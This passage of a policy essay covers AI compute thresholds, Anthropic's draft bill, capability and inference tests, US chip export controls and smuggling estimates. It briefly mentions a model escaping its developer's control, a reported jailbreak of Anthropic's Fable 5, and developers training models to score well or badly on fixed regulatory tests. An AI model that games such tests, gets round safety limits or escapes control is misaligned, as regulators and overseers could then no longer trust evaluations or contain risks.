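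No single threshold can accommodate both pressures. If a government sets its threshold at 10²⁶ now, a tenth of what the leaders use, it would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years to stay at a tenth of their compute, but lower it to 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the same capability. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 144, and which one is right depends on the government's purpose. A government that wants early warning of new dangers needs a threshold that rises with the leaders' compute, because new capabilities tend to appear in their models first. If it wants to know about every model that could help with a particular kind of attack, it needs a threshold that falls.

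Regulators need two thresholds to serve both purposes. A low one that requires only notification would show them who is catching up, while a higher one, or a test of company size, could trigger audits and detailed reports. The low threshold can't keep falling indefinitely. At the 60-fold rate, the 20,000-chip cluster that needs five months to produce a capability today would need about an hour two years later. Universities and hobbyists could then produce the same capability with a modest number of chips, and a reporting rule would cover thousands of people whom officials couldn't realistically check. By that stage, protection has to come from outside the AI industry. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar point in its policy framework, which pairs duties on developers with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates".

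### How to count the compute

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the total training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

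The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

An inspector can check the result from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the developer achieved. The two figures should roughly agree. A large gap may mean that somebody has left out part of the training.

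For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should be the number of parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the EU's line. Counting the full trillion would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, above every threshold in the table. A statute that sets a threshold without defining how to count FLOP leaves room for this sort of dispute.

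Which work to count after the main training run is harder to define. Developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successes. Most of that compute may go into the attempts, so a developer who counted only the learning would report too little. EU guidance also counts compute used to generate artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act would count the original run and any later "substantial modification", according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

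Counting modifications stops companies from avoiding the threshold by building on an existing model, but it may be unfair to small firms. If a company added 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training to Llama 3.1, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the FRONTIER Act's definition would cover the result. That seems right, since the company would have used more compute than the original training did. But if a start-up makes a small change to an open model that already took 10²⁶ FLOP, whether it becomes a frontier developer depends on how "substantial" is interpreted. The rule would be clearer for small firms if it also required the company's own contribution to meet a minimum, such as a third of the original compute.

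The timing of the duties also matters. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covers a company that has trained a frontier model or has "initiated the training" of one, so regulators don't have to wait for a finished model, and a developer can't avoid the law by stopping just short of release. If a training run takes several months, this could give officials a useful head start in the short-timeline scenario.

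### The dispute over Anthropic's 10²⁵

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company confirmed that the draft represents the policy framework it published in June. The draft used a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it had called a threshold of 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

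David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, immediately objected to the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, though he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his broader accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

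Anthropic's framework combines a compute threshold with a financial one. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who leads the company's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter was less sure, because competitive models now take billions of dollars in capital and a handful of promising start-ups might qualify.

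Sacks is right about the numbers. With compute growing fourfold a year, a company at 10²⁵ is more than three years behind the leaders, and by the rental estimate above it may have spent only about $21 million on the run. A law that used 10²⁵ alone would catch start-ups. The objection is much weaker against the framework's combined test, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a compliance department. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the size test stays in the final text, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration.

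How far a model trails the leaders is also a poor measure of its danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁵ model trained today can do about what a 10²⁶ model could do in late 2024, when 10²⁶ was the usual American threshold. By that estimate, Anthropic has kept the old standard and adjusted it for better algorithms. Companies that offer such models in Europe already have duties under EU rules at the same threshold, so part of the cost Sacks describes already exists.

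Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares this unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act and notes that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and automated AI research. A bill with a threshold ten times lower can therefore still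 be weaker, and comparing the two by FLOP numbers alone would rank them wrongly.

### Thresholds on company size and spending

Most of the American rules already combine compute with a measure of company size. California's lawmakers arrived at theirs by bargaining. An early California State Assembly committee analysis describes adding a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to protect smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis lists changes made to satisfy opponents, including raising that figure to $500 million and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

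A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes going further and regulating mainly by company. A characteristic of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute, would trigger the rules, which would concern the developer's procedures more than any single model. This helps when algorithms improve quickly, because a company that spends billions on AI stays covered however little compute its next model takes. Models that the company uses only internally are covered too. In the short scenario, where much of the progress happens inside AI companies, regulators may need to see internal use most of all.

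Revenue is a worse measure than development spending because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it has sold anything. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan set a revenue threshold of $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act instead uses AI development spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a business to avoid coverage by splitting up. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued that tying coverage to research investment would spare smaller innovators from red tape, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

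A spending test on its own will miss a small team that cheaply matches last year's best model, and efficiency gains make this more common. It will also miss developers who copy or modify a powerful open model. Size tests work well for expensive duties such as audits, because those duties then fall on companies that can pay. But they are a poor way to find out who has a dangerous model, so a notification rule should probably not include one.

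### Thresholds on measured capability

A more direct approach would be to regulate models that can do dangerous things, however much compute they took to train. Anthropic's framework allows for this in future because the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that efficiency gains will undermine FLOP thresholds and lists benchmark scores among the possible replacements, along with revenue, number of users and how the model is used.

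The American government has already restricted an AI model because of its capabilities, though no law set a threshold for doing so. In June 2026, amid concern about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. He sees the episode as a reason to legislate, since officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers written for other purposes.

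However, a model must be tested before anyone knows whether it meets a capability threshold, and the law has to specify who must run the tests. Requiring every developer to run them would be expensive and mostly pointless. Regulators can use a FLOP threshold as an inexpensive way to select who has to test, then use the results to decide what happens next. An earlier version of SB 53 partly took this approach by requiring developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them.

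California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, tried to include capability in its compute threshold. In the version described by *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP and also smaller ones that developers expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. The second part would have covered smaller models as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would by now cover models of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the number in Anthropic's draft. But this approach creates uncertainty for developers, who would have to predict a model's performance before training it and could argue about which tests show that two models are equal. A regulator could reduce these disputes by publishing a fixed set of tests, but developers might then train their models to score well or badly on them.

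### The gap at inference

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. This computation doesn't add to the training total. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that relies heavily on inference. These figures are illustrative, but a gap much smaller than 100-fold would be enough to get a model under California's threshold.

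Ansari found that none of the EU, American and British regimes addresses inference. Drawing on research by Pistillo and Villalobos, the paper lists three other ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of old models, and expanding a small model into a larger one. A good rule for counting training compute can cover these three because each involves some training, but it can't cover extra inference.

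A threshold on inference compute would be a poor remedy, because total use is a poor measure of danger. Generating one token takes about 2N FLOP, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ for a model the size of Llama 3.1. OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on such a model, so a popular chatbot would pass 10²⁵ in 30 hours by answering ordinary questions. AI systems have used 500,000 tokens on a day-long research task, and a user who ran 1,000 such attempts on the same model would use only 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An inference threshold low enough to cover that user would be thousands of times too low for the chatbot.

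A limit per user or per task would fit the problem better, but it would require cloud companies or AI developers to monitor individual requests, which raises much greater privacy concerns than monitoring a few large training runs. Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms for governing inference and found that companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But these work only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. None was adequate against a capable state, and monitoring by cloud providers doesn't cover people who run an open model on their own machines.

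Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but can't govern what happens afterwards. A more modest fix needs no new threshold. The law could require developers above the training threshold to test their models with as much inference compute as a determined customer could afford, so that the results reflect what the models can do at their best. That would still leave out models below the threshold, which is another reason to keep the notification threshold low.

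### Changing the number

At a threefold yearly gain, a threshold that officials review every year is out of date by a factor of three just before each review. At the highest estimate, the factor would be 60. Annual review therefore works reasonably well if progress is slow but badly if it is fast. A rule that needs new legislation for each update is likely to fail in either case.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general change who counts as a covered developer, but they removed that provision and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules under its law, according to Bullock, while New York gave some to its Department of Financial Services. Anthropic's framework calls for a government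 agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against overly broad discretion.

Getting the threshold right matters more in a federal law, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Today a state can correct a threshold that Congress has neglected. Hashim criticizes the Anthropic draft because it would remove this option without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would always need another act of Congress. Changing a FLOP threshold fixed in a federal statute would also need another act, unless Congress gave an agency the power to raise or lower it.

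## Setting export controls on AI chips and rented computing

A training-compute threshold only binds developers subject to the laws of the government that sets it. American officials can't make a company in Shanghai test its models, but they can make it harder for that company to get chips. They have tried to since 2022, tightening and loosening the controls several times. Most of what people know about setting such controls comes from that record.

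Whoever designs a chip control has to settle five questions.

| Question | Tighter answer | Looser answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which chips? | Cover slower chips too, or add limits on memory and networking | Cover only the fastest chips |
| Which countries? | Require licences for every country except close allies | Require them only for countries under an arms embargo |
| Which users? | Include any company with a parent in a restricted country, wherever it operates | Include only named companies or military users |
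| Sale or rental? | Treat renting out many chips like exporting them | Control only shipments |
| How to judge applications? | Presume refusal | Decide case by case, or approve automatically |

The answers depend on one another. A control based only on the destination country misses a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A control based on ownership catches the subsidiary if the seller finds out who owns it, but does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips from an independent data centre.

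Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no such default, so a government that switches to it can let many more chips through without changing which chips need a licence. Outsiders may only notice when the shipments arrive.

### The American record since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China the fastest AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. The chip limit combined calculating speed with the speed of data exchange with other chips, and BIS set it just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time. Officials gave China's military modernisation as the reason.

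Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, which put them outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the data-exchange test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the change as closing loopholes. Officials could find this loophole in a product catalogue, and the decision to close it is more clearly linked to something measurable than any other in the record. Another round of controls in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for a steady supply of data.

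The most ambitious tightening came in January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing worldwide and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners got easier access. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still supplying buyers who accepted security conditions.

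Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The decision doesn't seem to have been based on a measurement. The biggest news about Chinese AI in those months was DeepSeek's release of a strong reasoning model, which people used to argue both that controls were too weak and that they were pointless.

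Trade bargaining explains more of what happened later in 2025. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In November it suspended that extension for a year (BIS, 2025), after Washington and Beijing reached a trade truce in which China paused new controls on rare earths.

The January 2026 loosening let exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China without facing a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said this was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Officials may well have set the limits to fit products they had already decided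 to allow.

As conditions of the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security capped shipments to China at 50% of those to American customers and required tests by a US laboratory and checks on remote users. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that the May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries clarified an existing licence requirement and did not add a new control. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing that rule.

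Officials mostly tightened the controls after seeing evidence about hardware, such as a chip built to fit under a limit, and loosened them after complaints, trade talks or a change of president. None of these decisions seems to have depended on how capable Chinese models were or how soon officials expected very capable AI, although both should affect how tight the controls are.

### The November 2026 rule

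BIS had long treated renting out computing power as legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. According to the opinion, a company that provides computing power over a network is not exporting anything. So a company could install Nvidia servers in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer that couldn't have imported them. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

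The new rule narrows that opinion but does not withdraw it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The bureau worries that rented chips could help train or run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

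"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. If a data centre operator imports chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer in amounts above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

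Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that online shops and social media show their users, are exempt. BIS considers them harmless, but the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is doing.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened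 import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule also makes it harder to have restricted chips manufactured abroad. Chip factories must presume an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have evidence otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways designers in higher-risk countries could overcome that presumption.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to future exports. The requirement is a sharp change for companies that relied on BIS's May guidance, which told bona fide data centre operators they did not have to stop. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's new statements about the legality of past deployments contestable.

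BIS announced the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though he has since returned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described plans for such a rule in August. The scandal probably sped up a measure that officials already wanted, and the main evidence for the rule was suspected diversion.

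### What fits under the limit

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 of them. Dividing the limit by the bit length gives the speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. In 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, they perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some longer runs would look like this:

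| Training run | FLOP | Time with 760 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Largest Llama 3.1, released in 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Today's leading models | About 10²⁷ | 106 years |

Training on 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek partly did, could cut these times roughly in half. Even then, a company renting just under the limit in one place could not match the compute used to train today's leading models, but it could repeat the training run that made DeepSeek famous.

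As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more capable models within the limit unless BIS lowers it. A full year of training at the limit gives about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a hundredth of what leading models use. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that amount of computing will be enough to match today's leading models in a little over four years, or in two years if they become ten times as efficient each year. The limit is set in a regulation, which BIS can amend quickly, so it is easier to update than a threshold in a statute.

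The limit is much less restrictive for inference. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could generate about 32 billion tokens a day with a model the size of Llama 3.1. That is enough for 64,000 research tasks of up to eight hours each, at the 500,000 tokens per task that Chan and colleagues used. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text, but even a tenth as many tasks would be the work of a large research staff. If AI comes to do most AI research, a limit designed around training runs will still allow a lot of that research.

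Inference is also easy to spread out, because copies of a model don't need to communicate with one another. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and perhaps never create a "linked" data centre. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them overseas.

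Another gap is in the United States itself. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote access in general.

The rule has already had commercial effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI gives SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. Two weeks is too short to tell how much of that business will resume under licences or move elsewhere.

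### How many chips get through

One way to estimate chip smuggling is to compare the trade statistics of two countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of about $3.2 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per chip, the difference would equal about 90,000 chips.

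SemiAnalysis's estimate is far higher. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Using the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a slightly higher number. The true count could be lower because newer chips each draw more power, but those chips are also faster.

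Part of the SemiAnalysis evidence is public. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The figures also include ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, because they fall under the same customs code.

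Prices are better evidence of diversion. Nanos and colleagues find that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At Megaspeed's average price, $11 billion would buy around 325,000 chips. Licensed H200s could account for only a small part of that, since 40,000 of them would cost about $1.4 billion. The public figures are strong evidence of large-scale diversion, but the rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

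Individual cases show how hard it is to be certain whether chips have been smuggled. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company at the government's request, it found about 86,000 and couldn't locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visits to more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

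Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes research that found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be roughly right compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but the better comparison for export policy is with China's total AI compute. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of that total.

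### What the controls have achieved

China has much less compute than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%, although its data covered only a minority of clusters. The gap is even wider in chip design. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that at the end of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96% of global AI compute, leaving 4% for all other designers, including Huawei, China's leading one. But those figures don't show who uses the chips. Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the total, and Chinese organizations hold some of them.

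China's own production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C does about 80% as many calculations per second as an H100, so meeting the plan would give China the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s that year. That is well under half of what SemiAnalysis believes has been smuggled. If its estimate is anywhere near right, enforcement could matter more to China's supply over the next year or two than Huawei's growth in production.

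The gap in models, four to seven months by the estimates given earlier, is smaller than the gap in chips might suggest. Critics see this as a sign that the controls have failed, since China is less than a year behind after four years of restrictions. Supporters reply that China might have caught up entirely without the controls, and that nobody has yet tested controls that worked as written.

If leading developers' compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, "effective compute" grows about twelvefold a year. A country with a fifth as much compute as the leader, as in Epoch AI's 2025 figures, would then trail by roughly eight months. This is close to the observed gap, so the country's models may be about as far behind as the difference in compute implies. The match could be a coincidence, because national totals don't show the size of any developer's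 largest training run.

At the same growth rate, if stopping all smuggling and rental cut China's compute in half, Chinese developers would fall about three more months behind. If AI keeps improving at today's pace, that is a small gain for the trade disputes it would cause. If AI research becomes automated and progress speeds up tenfold, the same three months would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The value of tight controls therefore depends a great deal on the timeline.

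Enforcement wouldn't produce this effect immediately, either, because chips already in China will keep working for years and the controls mainly limit how fast China's stock grows. American Action Forum draws a similar conclusion from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed their targets' technology without preventing it. It advises policymakers to treat chip controls as a way to slow China down.

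### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger American one. Chip controls barely affect this because the American company generates the answers on its own chips. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a developer could buy ten billion tokens of output for $100,000 without using any of its own chips to generate them. It would still need compute to train on the output, but much less than it would need to develop the same abilities from scratch.

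OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Distillation is hard to measure from outside, because a model that gives similar answers may have learned from similar public text. A developer that relies on distillation stays behind the model it copies, so the method helps followers more than it helps developers trying to take the lead.

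To limit distillation, a government has to control access to models. The United States has already used export powers to do this. American Action Forum reports that the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safety limits. Unlike the chip decisions, this one was based on what a model could do. But officials were worried about cyberattacks, not distillation, and Anthropic had to withdraw public access to Fable 5 altogether.

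An AI company can take measures that are less drastic and much cheaper than removing a model from the market. It can check who its customers are, look for accounts that send millions of systematic questions, and hide the detailed reasoning that makes a model's answers most useful for training. These measures work best when companies share what they learn, since a customer that one company has blocked can open an account with another.

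### The case for looser controls

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government began requiring licences for the H20, a slower chip it had designed for China. Revenue pays for research, so in principle a large enough loss could weaken the American lead that the controls are supposed to protect. Supporters of the controls usually reply that AI chips are in short supply and Nvidia can sell most of them to someone else. This argument is convincing for leading chips in a boom, but weaker for a product like the H20, which Nvidia made for a single market. It would fail if demand collapsed.

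Allied resentment helped to end the Diffusion Rule. The November rule affects fewer countries but may offend them more. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company can bring into Malaysia after filing some reports, which looks like a commercial advantage for American cloud providers. The exemption has a practical justification, because BIS can investigate an American company far more easily than a foreign one. But governments that feel singled out have less reason to help catch smugglers, and American officials can't stop diversion through Malaysia without help from Malaysian customs. A licence exemption for any company that accepts inspections, wherever it has its headquarters, would address this better. It would also require BIS to carry out more inspections than it has so far.

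Allies can undercut controls they don't share. The American Action Forum notes that American rules have usually been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, which lets foreign suppliers take the business American companies give up. This matters less for the leading chips, almost all of which depend on American designs or tools, than for chipmaking machines, where the United States produces 41% of the value and Europe and Japan 24% each. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would press allies to adopt similar restrictions.

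China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The suspension of the affiliates rule suggests such threats can work, at least where American industry depends on Chinese materials. An official who tightens chip controls should expect to bargain over them later, and a control the government is willing to trade away for rare earths won't provide much long-term security.

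Supporters of looser controls also argue that restrictions push China to build its own chip industry. If Chinese companies could buy good American chips, they would have less reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei would have less money to improve them. This is roughly the thinking behind the January 2026 policy. But China's drive for independent chipmaking began before the 2022 controls, and Huawei seems to be limited mainly by how many chips it can make, not how many it can sell. If so, letting in H200s adds to China's total compute without slowing Huawei much. Controls on chipmaking machines limit Huawei's production more directly. They also complement chip controls, because refusing to sell China advanced chips would achieve little if it could easily make its own.

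The argument about Chinese chipmaking depends more on timing than the other arguments do. A factory that China starts building because of today's controls may take several years to produce chips in large numbers. If AI does most AI research by 2028, that factory will come too late to matter, while a smuggled or rented cluster can begin training within weeks. If AI doesn't reach that point until the 2040s, even a small boost to Chinese chipmaking could outweigh a few months' delay in the 2020s. An official who thinks short timelines are likely has good reason to favour tight limits on sales and rentals now. One who expects longer timelines should care more about chipmaking machines and cooperation with allies, and should be more willing to sell older chips.

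## Tracking where chips are and how they are used

An export licence records a chip's intended destination, but officials have mostly relied on trade statistics, leaks and warehouse visits to find out where chips actually go. Estimates of smuggling range from tens of thousands of chips to more than a million, and better tracking would narrow that range. It could also show who is renting chips and, with much more effort, what the renters are computing.

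### Registers and customer checks

A register of large clusters lists each one's owner, location and speed. According to Ansari, President Biden's revoked executive order required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast internal networks. Reaching that speed on 16-bit numbers takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The order would not have covered a 20,000-chip cluster, though one that size can pass California's training threshold in under five months. BIS's November limit on rented computing is about 130 times lower than the order's reporting threshold, so a register meant to support that limit would have to include much smaller clusters.

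Owners supply their own registry entries, so officials need independent evidence to check them against. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not whether it is training AI or modelling the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

A register of individual chips works more like the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. Each chip gets an identifier at the factory, and every owner reports the chip until somebody scraps it. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so the first entry is easy to enforce. Later entries are harder to enforce because every new owner has to file one. With both registers, officials could check whether the chips sold to a country match the chips declared there.

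Neither register shows who is using a rented chip. To find out, governments can require cloud companies to verify each customer's identity, real owners and stated purpose, as banks already do. The November rule on rented computing relies on such checks.

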